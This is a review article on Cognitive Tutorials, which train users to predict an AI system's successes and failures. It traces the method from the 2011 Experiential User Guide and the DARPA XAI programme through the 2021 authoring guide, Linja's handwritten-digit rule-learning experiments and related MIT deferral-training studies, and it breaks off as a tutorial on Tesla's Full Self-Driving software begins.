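# The Cognitive Tutorial: training people to predict when an AI system will succeed and fail

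## Why explain an AI system through its behaviour? The idea before 2021

A Cognitive Tutorial is a short training that people take before they use an AI system. It teaches them what the system tends to do well, where it tends to fail and how to recognise the signs of each. They do not need to learn the system's algorithms. Shane Mueller, Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman and colleagues set out the method in an authoring guide in 2021. The idea is about ten years older, and most of the reasons for it come from psychology.

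In *Explicit Rule Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that Mueller supervised, Linja (2023) describes a self-driving car that keeps to the right where the road has clear lane lines. Where the lines are missing, it drives down the centre, partly in the oncoming lane. The driver must decide whether to take over, ideally before the unmarked stretch begins. A driver who has learned this tendency can watch for missing lines ahead and get ready, whereas knowing how the cameras feed a neural network would not obviously help.

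Cognitive Tutorials are unrelated to Cognitive Tutors, the adaptive software for teaching school mathematics described in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*.

### Mental models, kinds of explanation and trust

Mueller is a psychologist at Michigan Technological University, and Hoffman works at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. Klein, of the research company MacroCognition, came to the subject from studying how experts make decisions under pressure. Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model from research on firefighters and summarises it in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (2020). In this model, an experienced person sizes up the situation, which brings a plausible course of action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. Both steps depend on the person's understanding of how fires behave, and a wrong understanding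 can lead to a wrong action just as quickly. Users' beliefs about a piece of software matter a good deal for the same reason.

Psychologists call such a picture a mental model. It is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what the system will do next. Designers use the term similarly. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of advice for people who build AI products, adds that mental models help set expectations about what a product can and can't do. Even a simple mental model can be useful, as it is for the driver in Linja's example, who needs only one sentence about lane lines.

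Local and global explanations can both help a user build a mental model of a system. A local explanation gives the reason for one output, such as a bank's software refusing a particular loan, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. Many researchers use "global" for descriptions of how a system works internally, but a user can understand that and still not know when the system will make a mistake. The Cognitive Tutorial is global in the sense that it describes how the system tends to behave.

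In practice, people mix the two kinds of explanation. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, report on a large collection of cases in which one person explained a complex system to another. Explanations of how a system works often included particular instances, and explanations of a single decision often included a generalisation. So training can aim at general understanding and still consist largely of examples.

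The last term is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation, so more trust is not always better. A driver who relies on the car on marked roads but distrusts it on unmarked ones has calibrated trust, even if their average level of trust is modest. Hoffman and colleagues warn against treating calibrated trust as a state that users reach and then keep. People at work feel a shifting mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, and their reliance can collapse after a single mistake that no human would make.

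### The 2011 forerunner

Mueller and Klein (2011), in *Improving Users' Mental Models of Intelligent Software Tools*, proposed an Experiential User Guide because people can learn to operate an intelligent tool and still not know when to believe its output. An ordinary manual does little about this. As Linja later put it, people use help manuals "just in time", searching by keyword for the page that might solve their current problem. So users who don't suspect a problem have no reason to search the manual.

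The guide's remedy was to give users experience with the tool. They would try it, watch it succeed and fail, and above all learn its boundary conditions, the circumstances in which it stops performing competently. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) later described this approach as showing both how a system works and how it doesn't, and classed it as a global explanation taught through individual cases. The later Cognitive Tutorial kept this combination of global explanation and individual cases.

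Evidence that the guide worked is harder to find. In the same retrospective, Mueller and colleagues cite the 2011 article for its argument but report no measured effect on users. One of their tables lists experiential training as "necessary" for understanding intelligent machines, which is a stronger claim than they support, because they don't compare it with, for example, a good ordinary manual. The guide is best treated as a reasonable hypothesis about teaching that later experiments would have to test.

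### The DARPA programme

The hypothesis gained a new use when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, set up a programme on explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The work has roots in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers built expert systems that could state their own goals and rules. Deep neural networks made the problem harder. A manager can follow a simple statistical model such as logistic regression, which weighs a handful of factors, and defend its results to shareholders and regulators, but nobody can do that by reading the internal values of a deep network.

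Hoffman and colleagues date the programme to 2018–2021, but preparatory work must have started earlier, because the group had finished a first literature review by February 2018. Developers in the programme built systems that generate explanations. Mueller, Hoffman, Klein and William Clancey, a veteran of the expert-system years, belonged to a team called Task Area 2, which supplied the psychology. They asked what makes an explanation good and how to tell whether one had worked.

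Their expanded review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), added nearly 200 references and a new part on studies that had tested explanations on people. They urged XAI researchers to report their participants, instructions, procedures and control conditions as experimental psychologists do, which suggests that most were not already doing so. They also pointed out that experiments on explanations tacitly leave participants to do much of the explaining themselves. To study mental models, they singled out as promising a task in which people predict what the AI will decide and are then interviewed about their reasons. Linja's later experiments rely on prediction tasks of this kind.

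During the programme's early phase its participants worked with a simple picture of explanation. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, give it in four steps:

1. The system generates an explanation.
2. The user receives it.
3. The user understands it.
4. Performance improves.

The picture gave developers a list of things to measure, from the user's satisfaction to the user's performance, and drew attention to the difference between local and global explanations. But Hoffman and colleagues came to call it "spoon feeding", because it leaves out whatever the user does between receiving an explanation and understanding it. They argued for teaching behaviour largely because of this omission.

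### From single outputs to general behaviour

For image classifiers, XAI methods typically produce a heat map, a coloured overlay on a picture. One way to make it is to have a program blank out a small patch of the picture, run the classifier again and record how much the output changes. The program repeats this across the whole picture and colours most strongly the patches that changed the output most. From the map alone, the user can learn which parts of that picture mattered for that output, but not what kinds of picture the classifier will get wrong.

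Mueller, Veinott and colleagues judged that recent research had favoured such local justifications. Hoffman and colleagues later supported this view with a scorecard that ranks explanations by how much they support users' own attempts to make sense of a system. Heat maps and lists of features rank near the bottom, and the group's survey of recent literature found that many systems still offered only such low-level explanations. Because the group designed the scale around its own theory of what users need, the survey is better evidence of what developers were producing than of whether those explanations failed users.

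Users, however, also have to deal with future cases. A local explanation comes with or after the output, which is too late for the driver on the unmarked road. It can still help the next time, but Linja observes that this depends on similar cases recurring and on the user recognising them. An experiment by Alam (2020) with a simulated medical diagnosis system gives this argument some support. Local justifications raised people's satisfaction with individual decisions at the time, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system. But people can feel that they understand a system and still predict its behaviour incorrectly. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues themselves cite the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's habit of overrating their grasp of complex things, and warn that extra explanatory material may raise trust without improving understanding.

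The argument centres on Hoffman and colleagues' first principle, that all explanation involves self-explanation. From the first instruction onwards, users fit what they hear to what they already believe, try out guesses and revise them, sometimes carefully and sometimes hardly at all. Educational research from the late 1980s onwards had found that students learn a good deal by explaining worked examples to themselves. A more recent experiment on nutrition choices, by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), is consistent with this. Participants who saw an AI system's explanation without its recommendation had to draw the conclusion themselves. They made better decisions and learned more than those who saw the recommendation alone or both together.

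That experiment is better evidence for active thinking than for tutorials, because its helpful material still explained individual recommendations. If people learn by working things out, a tutorial made up of ready-made statements about an AI system might be spoon feeding too. Hoffman and colleagues say that explanations can even impair learning when they do not encourage the learner to look for patterns. But Linja worries that learners who see only examples may focus on irrelevant features or assume that the machine sees things as a person would. A tutorial therefore has to give enough guidance to prevent these mistakes while leaving learners enough to work out for themselves.

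Examples of failure are especially useful for helping people reject wrong ideas about how a system works. Suppose a learner has seen a classifier label twenty pictures of turtles correctly. Those successes fit many theories, since the classifier might rely on the shell, the outline or the sand in the background. If it then labels a turtle as a rifle, a mistake that no human would make, the learner can rule out several of those theories. This is why the scorecard ranks failures above successes. The order of teaching also matters. Hoffman and colleagues caution that contrasts may help only someone who already knows what normal behaviour looks like. Failures that the learner cannot make sense of may just cause frustration and distrust.

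A person can explain a system without a program by studying its successes and failures, noticing a pattern and describing it in plain words. This is a non-algorithmic explanation, meaning one that people write or organise themselves. *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) presents the Cognitive Tutorial as one of several non-algorithmic methods that can "augment or replace" algorithmic ones. The argument so far supports "augment" much better than "replace", because it gives reasons to think that users need more than a heat map, such as instructions, comparisons and practice, but little reason to think that they would be better off without one.

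### What computed explanations do better

A computed explanation comes from the system itself and concerns the case at hand. If a doctor doubts the system's reading of a scan, a heat map can show which region of the scan the output depended on, while a tutorial can only describe a tendency that may not apply to that patient. When developers retrain the system, they can run the heat-map program on the new version at once, but someone has to check and rewrite the tutorial. Some people need to know why a system reached a particular decision, which is what the European "right to explanation" concerns, as Mueller, Veinott and colleagues describe it. Someone refused a loan, for example, gains little from a general lesson on the lender's software. Computed explanations have also improved people's performance in some experiments, and they can be especially helpful when the AI is wrong.

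Many computed explanations describe a simplified stand-in that a program has fitted to the actual model. Hoffman and colleagues argue that some simplification is unavoidable, because a complete and correct account of a complex system would be as complex as the system itself, so any version an ordinary user can understand leaves something out. Tutorials simplify too, and Linja acknowledges that the rules in them are not completely accurate. A tutorial can also be wrong because its author noticed the wrong pattern or mistook a few striking failures for a general tendency. Finding such a mistake requires checking the tutorial against the system's behaviour on new cases.

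A more awkward objection, based on the group's own list of principles, is that a tutorial explains the system before anything has surprised the learner. According to Mueller and colleagues, people want explanations when something surprises them. In Alam's diagnosis study, explanations changed trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. A tutorial can create a surprise by showing a failure the learner did not expect, in a setting where the mistake does no harm. The learner then has to remember the lesson, and recognise when it applies, once the system is in use.

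## The 2021 authoring guide: what a tutorial contains and how to write one

Mueller, Tan, Linja, Klein and Hoffman wrote their 2021 *Authoring Guide for Cognitive Tutorials for Artificial Intelligence* for people who have to write the lessons that users are supposed to remember. XAITK's *Psychological Models of Explanatory Reasoning*, a page in the DARPA programme's online toolkit, lists the guide among the team's technical reports.

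People who worked on the guide later outlined its method in Linja's dissertation and in ShadowBox's *Artificial Intelligence*, which is written for customers of Klein's training company. Linja also gives fuller advice on choosing and testing content, but that advice is for Explicit Rule Learning, a form of the tutorial that states a system's tendencies as if-then rules, so parts of it may go beyond the guide.

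### Who reads a tutorial and who writes it

ShadowBox places the tutorial between an instruction manual and a training module. Its readers are end users, who work with the system but will not build or repair it. The tutorial is meant to find and correct mismatches between a user's mental model and what the system does. It is also meant to teach newcomers early what experienced users learned slowly, including the system's boundary conditions, workarounds and common beginner mistakes. A tutorial for a translation agency might therefore cover uploading a document only briefly and focus on which passages to check.

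The author does not need to be an engineer. According to Linja, someone new to a system can develop the content within their first six weeks of using it, drawing on patterns they notice and feedback from experts. A newcomer has the advantage of still remembering what was confusing. But six weeks of ordinary use may not expose many rare failures, so the author will depend on the experts for those.

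### Finding the failures and choosing what to teach

For the early research, ShadowBox offers the Mental Model Matrix, a two-by-two grid for collecting what people believe about a system and about their own use of it. For an imaginary translation system, a well-informed user might fill it in like this:

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| System | How it works: it reuses patterns from texts that people have already translated. | How it fails: it translates some idioms word for word. |
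| User | How to make it work: rewrite idioms in plain words first. | How the user gets confused: fluent sentences look accurate even when they are wrong. |

Most users will fill in the table less well, and the author can compare their entries with what the system actually does. If several people write that the system handles idioms and a few trials show that it doesn't, the tutorial needs a lesson on idioms. The bottom row is easy to neglect, but even a complete list of the system's faults won't help someone who takes fluent prose as proof of a correct translation.

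The author also needs cases near the boundary between success and failure. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They concluded that trainers need many such edge cases and must be able to help users notice when a situation is approaching one. In one of their examples, a machine translation user who knows that idioms and colloquialisms cause trouble can anticipate errors.

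An author can locate a boundary by changing an input slightly and seeing whether the output changes too. Suppose the system mistranslates "He kicked the bucket". The author can try "He kicked the red bucket". If the system translates that correctly, the problem is probably the figurative meaning rather than the word "bucket".

This kind of research usually produces more material than a short tutorial can hold. Linja gives priority to tendencies that are common and to those with serious consequences, but does not rank one criterion above the other. The two can easily conflict. A translation system might get the tone of emails slightly wrong every day and drop the word "not" from a medical instruction once a year. For a hospital, the rare failure clearly belongs in the tutorial, even if that means leaving out a common one.

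Linja also wants each rule to come with the context in which it applies, its known limits and the changes to the input that might alter the result. Rules should overlap as little as possible, so that the learner can tell which one to use. Because space is limited and learners can remember only so many patterns, even a good tutorial will leave out some failures, and its author should warn users to expect them.

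### How much technical detail to include

According to Linja, the method considers the data a system requires, how it represents and models them, its underlying computations and algorithms, and the form of its output. Linja says these things inform the tutorial, so the tutorial's author has to look into them, but the user may never hear of most of them.

For example, the author might learn that the developers trained the translation system mainly on news reports and official documents, which suggests it will struggle with slang. The author tests this guess, confirms it and tells users to check slang carefully. It is worth mentioning the training data too, so that users can work out for themselves that song lyrics may also be a problem. Linja likewise asks authors to explain the likely reason for a tendency as far as they can. A reasonable test for any technical detail is whether it helps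 users predict what the system will do. The number of layers in the neural network would help almost no one do that.

The interviews mostly support this division. More than half of the participants mentioned needing to know about the data or to see how the system responded to more inputs, while fewer wanted to understand its inner workings. But six of the 18 sometimes wanted detailed technical explanations, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that developers tend to underestimate how many users can follow them. An optional technical appendix would serve these users without slowing down everyone else.

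### The formats

Linja lists ten formats by name. For the translation system, the main ones might work as follows:

- In a walkthrough, the author takes the learner through one document from beginning to end and points out which parts of the translation need checking.
- In a forced-choice scenario, the learner sees two sentences and must say which one the system will get wrong before seeing either translation.
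- In an exercise on inducing errors, the learner writes sentences of their own and tries to make the system fail.
- Contrasting cases put two similar inputs with different results side by side, such as the two sentences about the bucket.
- Unlearning a wrong rule begins with something many users believe, for instance that long sentences cause most errors. The learner then sees long, plain sentences that the system translates well and short idioms that it doesn't.
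- A cheat sheet is a single page to keep beside the screen, with a list of the kinds of passage to check.
- In a ShadowBox exercise, the learner ranks several passages of a contract by how badly they need a human check, writes down the reasons and then compares both with the answers of experienced users.

Linja's list also includes a more elaborate contrast, the semifactual–counterfactual sequence. A semifactual changes the input but not the result, while a counterfactual changes both. For example, "My uncle kicked the bucket" still produces the mistranslation, but "He kicked the red bucket" does not. After seeing both, a learner has reason to ignore who did the kicking and pay attention to whether the phrase is figurative.

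The ShadowBox exercise is older than the guide and comes from training in other kinds of skilled work. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, describe a scenario that stops at certain decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a set of options, typically three to six, and explains the ranking in writing. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to look for. The training includes carefully prepared accounts of how experts thought about the same decision, so, as Klein says elsewhere, no expert has to be present.

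Adapting this exercise to AI raises the question of who counts as an expert. An excellent translator who has never used the system can judge its translations but may not know when to expect a bad one. The exercise needs people who know how the tool behaves, and for a newly released tool, no such people may exist yet.

Neither Linja nor ShadowBox gives a rule for choosing among the formats, but the formats demand different amounts of effort from the learner. A learner can sit through a walkthrough without thinking much. A forced choice requires the learner to commit to a prediction and find out whether it was right. Linja supports this kind of practice by citing Bjork and Bjork, who argue in their work on "desirable difficulties" that people remember material better when they have to produce answers and retrieve what they learned. A cheat sheet takes almost no effort, but the learner can still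 consult it after forgetting the rest of the tutorial.

Inducing errors also requires a working copy of the system and a setting where mistakes are harmless. Both are easy to arrange for translation. For a self-driving car, the author would probably have to use recordings or a simulator and lose some of the freedom that makes the exercise attractive.

### Checking what people have learned

An obvious way to test learners is to show them new inputs and ask what the system will do with each. Linja suggests that the answers can include a level of confidence, from "definitely" one output, through "unsure", to "definitely" the other. This helps distinguish between learners with the same number of correct answers, because a learner who is certain and wrong will not check the system's output, while one who is unsure might.

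Test results can also reveal weaknesses in the tutorial. If most learners miss the same item, the author may have left out a tendency or explained it badly. This only works if the test cases resemble the ones users will meet at work. If the author draws the test from the same few striking failures as the lessons, the scores will be misleadingly high.

Another measure of a mental model that Klein describes is the percentage of ideas and relations in a user's explanation of the system that also appear in an expert's. This comparison may reveal misunderstandings that a prediction test would miss. But a learner can repeat an expert's explanation faithfully and still not notice that the next sentence contains an idiom, so the prediction test should count for more in a Cognitive Tutorial.

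ShadowBox reports that people have used the tutorial for machine translation, where many users know how to operate the system but not why it makes mistakes. The example shows that someone can write such a tutorial for a real product, but not how it affects users, since the company gives no figures on whether they caught more errors afterwards.

### The AIQ toolkit

The tutorial is part of Klein's "Artificial Intelligence Quotient" (AIQ), a set of tools. The announcement in ShadowBox's *AIQ* lists it alongside the team's scorecard for explanations and a set of rating scales for how explainable a system is. The company's current toolkit adds the Mental Model Matrix, and ShadowBox's *Services* also mentions collaborative XAI, in which users share and discuss their own explanations. Most of these tools help developers and researchers design or assess a system, while the tutorial teaches the system's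 users directly. The matrix can supply misconceptions for the tutorial to correct. One of the company's stated goals for its AI services is to increase the adoption of AI systems, which can conflict with calibrated trust because an honest tutorial on a poor system should persuade some people to use it less.

### Professionals who would rather explore

The team's own interviews raise a serious objection to all this preparation. Hoffman and colleagues conducted them for the Stakeholder Playbook, a list of what people in different roles need to have explained about an AI system. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and included seven prepared questions, with follow-ups about particular experiences. A number of participants said they preferred to "poke around" in a system to get a feel for it. One, who had to present results to military commanders, described changing one input at a time to see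 the effect, or doing the analysis separately and comparing the answers. If the tool still made no sense, this person didn't use it.

Although Hoffman and colleagues had published a guide to preparing explanations, they concluded that exploration matters more than prepared explanations. In *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems*, the earlier version of the study, Hoffman, Klein and colleagues (2021) had linked the preference for exploration to differences in cognitive style. If they were right, some users will welcome a walkthrough that others find tedious, so no single format will suit everyone.

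The interactive formats partly address the objection. Inducing errors is already a form of exploration, and a forced choice lets learners try out their own ideas before they hear the author's. Guidance can also make exploration more productive. Suppose a failure affects one typical input in 200. A user who tries 30 such inputs has only about a 14% chance of seeing it, since 1 − (199/200)³⁰ ≈ 0.14. An author who has already found the failure can show it to the learner in the first five minutes.

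The interviews are encouraging about the content of a tutorial. Participants wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as well as how it works, and they often asked for edge cases. They objected mainly to having someone else decide what they would look at. Prepared scenarios don't resolve that objection, because the learner can explore only what the author thought to include. One participant wanted to know how well a model's training data matched the data that the participant was analysing that day. To find out, a user needs access to the real system and their own data, and often a person to ask. Several participants had gone to the developers with questions, and one had learned more from YouTube than from anybody else. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against explaining a system only once, during training, because the system and the work around it keep changing.

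Dropping the tutorial because of these interviews would be a mistake. The researchers found the participants through professional contacts, and all the participants had postgraduate degrees. Only four described themselves as end users, and none of the four had that as their main role at the time. The interviews also recorded what people liked, and nobody tested whether people who explored a system on their own could predict its mistakes better than those who had some instruction first.

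An author should worry more about whether busy people will take the training. One participant said that users won't use a new system if they can't work out how to operate it within ten minutes without training.

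## Testing the method on a digit classifier

In four experiments, Linja measured how well psychology students could predict the output of a program that labels handwritten digits. Few people would need a tutorial for such a program, but an experimenter can run it on hundreds of images and count how often each tendency holds.

### Explicit Rule Learning

Explicit Rule Learning went through several versions during the experiments. In its final form, it has four steps:

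1. The author picks a few rules that together give a fair picture of how the system behaves.
2. The learner reads each rule on a Rule Card. This single page states the rule in words, shows success and failure examples, gives a figure for how often the rule holds and sums up how useful it is.
3. The learner begins Practice with Feedback by looking at a new input and predicting the system's output.
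4. Immediately after each prediction, the learner finds out whether it was right, which rule applied and why.

Linja expected stated rules to steer beginners away from irrelevant features and also to make mistakes easier to correct. If a learner misapplies a rule, the feedback can include the one they should have used, whereas a teacher can't easily tell which guess was at fault if the learner has formed private guesses from forty pictures.

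### Working out one rule

The program was a linear support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier that sorts images by drawing boundaries between categories. Its images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Linja put digits the classifier had labelled correctly next to ones it had labelled incorrectly and looked for visible differences. One was a gap in the outline of a zero. The classifier tended to read these zeros as 6s, possibly because an unfinished circle looks more like the 6s in its training data.

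Linja then measured base rates, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of cases. Linja collected 100 zeros with a gap and 100 closed zeros. The classifier read 78 of the zeros with a gap as 6, and 60 of the closed ones as 0. After similar counts for about twenty patterns, Linja kept the two with the highest base rates for each of four confusions (0 read as 6, 1 as 5, 3 as 2 and 4 as 9), which gave eight rules.

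Someone who follows the rule about gaps on all 200 zeros will be right 78 + 60 = 138 times, or 69% of the time. If the classifier gave every zero one of the two labels, it read 118 of them as 6, so a person who ignored the pictures and always answered "6" would score 59%. The rule improves on that by about ten percentage points, a useful but modest gain on these images.

The classifier labelled 89.2% of its test images correctly, but Linja told students to assume that it was right only half the time and selected images to match. This makes sense in an experiment, because with an ordinary mix of images a student could score 89% by predicting success every time, without learning anything about failures. But a base rate from a set with so many failures doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

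To see how much this matters, suppose the 200 zeros came from a collection in which the classifier misread half of all zeros as 6. The odds of a misreading were then 1 to 1 for all zeros in the collection and 78 to 22, or about 3.5 to 1, for zeros with a gap, so a gap multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Now suppose that in ordinary use the classifier misreads only 10.8% of zeros, in line with its overall error rate. The odds then start at about 0.12 to 1, and a gap raises them to about 0.43 to 1. The classifier would misread roughly 30% of zeros with a gap and 7% of closed ones.

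So a user should still expect the classifier to classify a zero with a gap as 0. The gap would be a good reason to check the label, but a Rule Card with the instruction to predict a 6 would be wrong more often than right.

### The four experiments

Each student worked through all four pairs of digits and received a different kind of training for each pair. Linja rotated the combinations across four versions of the experiment, so no kind of training always went with the easiest digits. After each training session, the student predicted the classifier's label for 32 images, making 128 predictions in all. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. "Practice only" means Practice with Feedback but no Rule Card.

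| Study | Students | Test images | No training | Examples only | Rule Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | Confusions in both directions, such as 0 read as 6 and 6 read as 0 | – | 51–56% | – | – | – |
| 2 | 51 | One direction only, chosen after a study of the classifier's patterns | 65% | 69% | – | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 45 | No repeats from the training, and each image fits only one rule | 73% | 81% | – | 87% | 92% |
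| 4 | 46 | As in Study 3 | 74% | – | 85% | 88% | 91% |

In Study 1, students saw 40 images for each pair of digits, showing only the classifier's successes, only its failures, or both. They scored 51% after seeing only successes and 55–56% when the training included failures. This fits the earlier argument that failures are more informative, though the effect is small. The study had no untrained condition, so we can't tell whether any of the training helped.

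The scoring in Study 1 also understated how well students did, because Linja counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A student who guessed on most images and answered "I don't know" on the rest would be expected to score below 50%. Study 2 did not offer that option, which may account for part of the increase in scores from Study 1.

Study 2 introduced the rules, and students who had them did better than students who had only examples. Students who practiced scored 73% with or without the Rule Card. The dissertation reports a significant difference between every pair of conditions, which is hard to reconcile with two identical scores. Linja then found that some images had appeared in both the training and the test, and that others fitted more than one rule, sometimes with conflicting answers. Study 3 replaced both kinds of image.

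Study 4 used the same images and also tested the Rule Card on its own. The card alone, practice alone, and the two together all beat no training by a clear margin. The combination did significantly better than the card alone, but practice alone did not differ significantly from either. In Study 3, by contrast, adding the card to practice had raised scores by a significant five points. The card probably helps a little, but practice is the better choice for a tutorial author who has time for only one.

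### Why the scores rose

The test and the wording of the instructions changed between Studies 2 and 3. Scores for the card and practice together rose from 73% to 92%, but scores for students with no training also rose, from 65% to 73%, which no tutorial could have caused. The larger rise is therefore not clear evidence that the tutorial had become much better.

It is fairer to compare trained and untrained people within each study. People given both the card and practice outscored untrained people by 8 points in Study 2, 19 in Study 3 and 17 in Study 4. The gap more than doubled once every test image fitted exactly one rule, as one would expect if the new images suited people who had learned the rules.

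The figures for the rule about gaps support the same conclusion. A student who applied it perfectly to the 200 zeros in the base-rate count would score 69%. Each pair of digits had a second rule, and students may have noticed other clues during practice, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 69% and 91%, so the rules must have held more often in the test than in the count. Studies 3 and 4 are therefore good evidence that students can learn a rule in a few minutes and apply it to new images, but poor evidence of how often the rule will give the right answer outside the experiment.

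The design may have hidden some of the benefit of training, because in three of the four versions students reached their untrained pair of digits after training on at least one other pair. They may already have learned to look for zeros that resemble sixes, or fours that resemble nines, which would raise their scores on the untrained pair.

The comparison between rules and examples has a more serious problem: students in the example-only condition looked at pictures but never made a prediction and had it corrected before the test. Students with the card and practice received stated rules as well as corrections, so either could explain their advantage. The practice-only condition doesn't separate the two, because the feedback named the rule after every answer, and a student would have met both rules within a few exercises. The study lacks a condition in which students practise on examples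 and learn only whether they were right.

Comparing Studies 3 and 4 gives a rough estimate of what the stated rule contributes, because both used the same test images and the Rule Cards showed the same pictures as the example-only training. Examples alone raised scores by 8 points over no training in Study 3, and the Rule Card alone raised them by 11 points in Study 4, which suggests that putting the rule into words adds about three points. This estimate is uncertain because the two studies had different students, and students had to keep each Rule Card on screen for at least a minute, while Linja mentions no such minimum for the examples.

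The students also took each test soon after the training, so none of the four experiments measured what they would still remember weeks later.

### Teaching people when to defer

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), a machine learning paper from MIT, describes a similar kind of training for people who can either do a task themselves or hand it to an AI system. In its experiment, 150 crowdworkers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they could give their own answer or press a button to let the AI answer. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so they knew exactly what a good lesson would be.

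An algorithm chose the teaching examples. It assumes that a learner who meets a new case recalls the taught examples that are similar enough and does what worked there. If none is similar enough, the learner falls back on old habits. The algorithm tries out possible examples, adds the one that would most reduce this imaginary learner's errors and repeats the process. If the best decision is the same for all the cases near each example, the result obeys a guarantee:

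loss with the chosen examples ≤ (1 − 1/e) × loss with the best possible set + (1/e) × loss with no teaching

Because 1/e is about 0.37, the loss falls at least 63% of the way from its value with no teaching to its value with perfect teaching.

Real learners were less reliable than the imaginary one. After answering each of nine teaching questions, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and wrote a rule in their own words. This comes close to the condition missing from Linja's experiments, in which people have practice and feedback but must find the rule themselves. Only 25 of the 50 people taught this way found the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, for instance that the AI was good at questions about people when it was actually good at questions about musicians.

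On the 15 test questions, workers whose lessons were accurate scored 62.8 and the other taught workers scored 53.5. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Some of that difference may be because careful readers both write better lessons and answer more questions correctly. Overall, the taught workers scored 58.2, and workers with no teaching scored 57.6. But the untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the teaching.

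In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar says that people whose lessons were accurate didn't always follow them.

Half the learners had failed to find the rules, so the next version of the training supplied them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group and revised the description when the program found counterexamples. The lessons resemble Explicit Rule Learning, except that the learner reads the rule only after trying a case and getting feedback.

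The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people used an image-recognition system to help them find traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Those who had the training were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who didn't (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Another group practised with feedback but never saw the rules, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two trained groups could easily be chance, given standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.4. The groups also practised on examples chosen by different algorithms. So there is still no clean measurement of how much a stated rule adds to practice.

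In the other task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Training didn't improve their scores, which were 74.4% with it and 75.0% without it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. People working alone scored only 52.8%, far below the AI, so someone who correctly distrusted an answer often couldn't supply a better one. GPT-3.5 also gave short explanations that sometimes expressed uncertainty, so even untrained people had some warning that an answer might be wrong.

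Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) revisited this negative result in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They first proposed two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones, among outputs that fit the pattern. In Linja's count, zeros with a gap have a coverage of 78/118, or 66%, and an error ratio of 78/22, or about 3.5. In the estimate for ordinary use, the error ratio falls to 0.43, just under the cutoff of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used. They note that a lower cutoff can make sense where mistakes are dangerous.

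They found patterns in GPT-3.5's errors that were common enough to teach. But when they tested how well the 2023 algorithm could recover known patterns, its descriptions averaged at most 3.25 on a five-point scale of agreement. Some of the rules taught in the MMLU experiment may therefore have been inaccurate.

Stringham and colleagues then reused those rules in a different test. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the rules and asked again. Like Linja's prediction task, this measures whether people can anticipate the AI's failures even when they don't know the answer themselves. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large (p = 0.0009, Cohen's d = 0.88). The result needs a control group, because everyone received the training and saw the same questions both times, so some people may have improved just by thinking about them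 twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because a pilot with crowdworkers had produced too many careless or confused answers.

The average also hides some large drops in accuracy. On questions about global facts, accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87%, but on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues think that people matched some questions to rules that didn't clearly apply. Linja's students mostly avoided this difficulty from Study 3 onwards, because every test image fitted exactly one rule. A user at work has to decide which rule, if any, fits the case.

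## From Tesla's driving software to systems that keep changing

For a fifth experiment, Linja switched from handwritten digits to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which Tesla released to a limited number of drivers in October 2021. FSD could steer, change lanes and respond to traffic lights and stop signs, but the driver still had to watch the road and take over when something went wrong. Drivers therefore needed to know the software's weaknesses, which Tesla had little commercial reason to advertise. Linja wrote a tutorial on those weaknesses without access to a car or its code.

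### What drivers complained about

The content came from online posts by drivers who were already using the software. Linja, Mamun and Mueller (2022), in *When Self-Driving Fails*, analysed posts from the first six weeks after the release. They split the posts into 273 statements, each about one event, and two coders sorted these by theme. The coders agreed on 71 statements about unexpected lane use, such as driving down the centre of the road, 43 about unexpected stopping or slowing, and 20 about timidness, such as hesitating to take a turn at a four-way stop.

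Linja turned this material into four rules, two about lanes and two about timidness. Linja gave priority to dangerous or common behaviour, and each rule also had to teach something about how the software behaves more broadly. The tutorial leaves out unexpected stopping, although it was more frequent than timidness and can easily cause a crash. Linja doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a rule needs a cue the driver can see in advance, and a car that brakes for something that isn't there gives very little warning.

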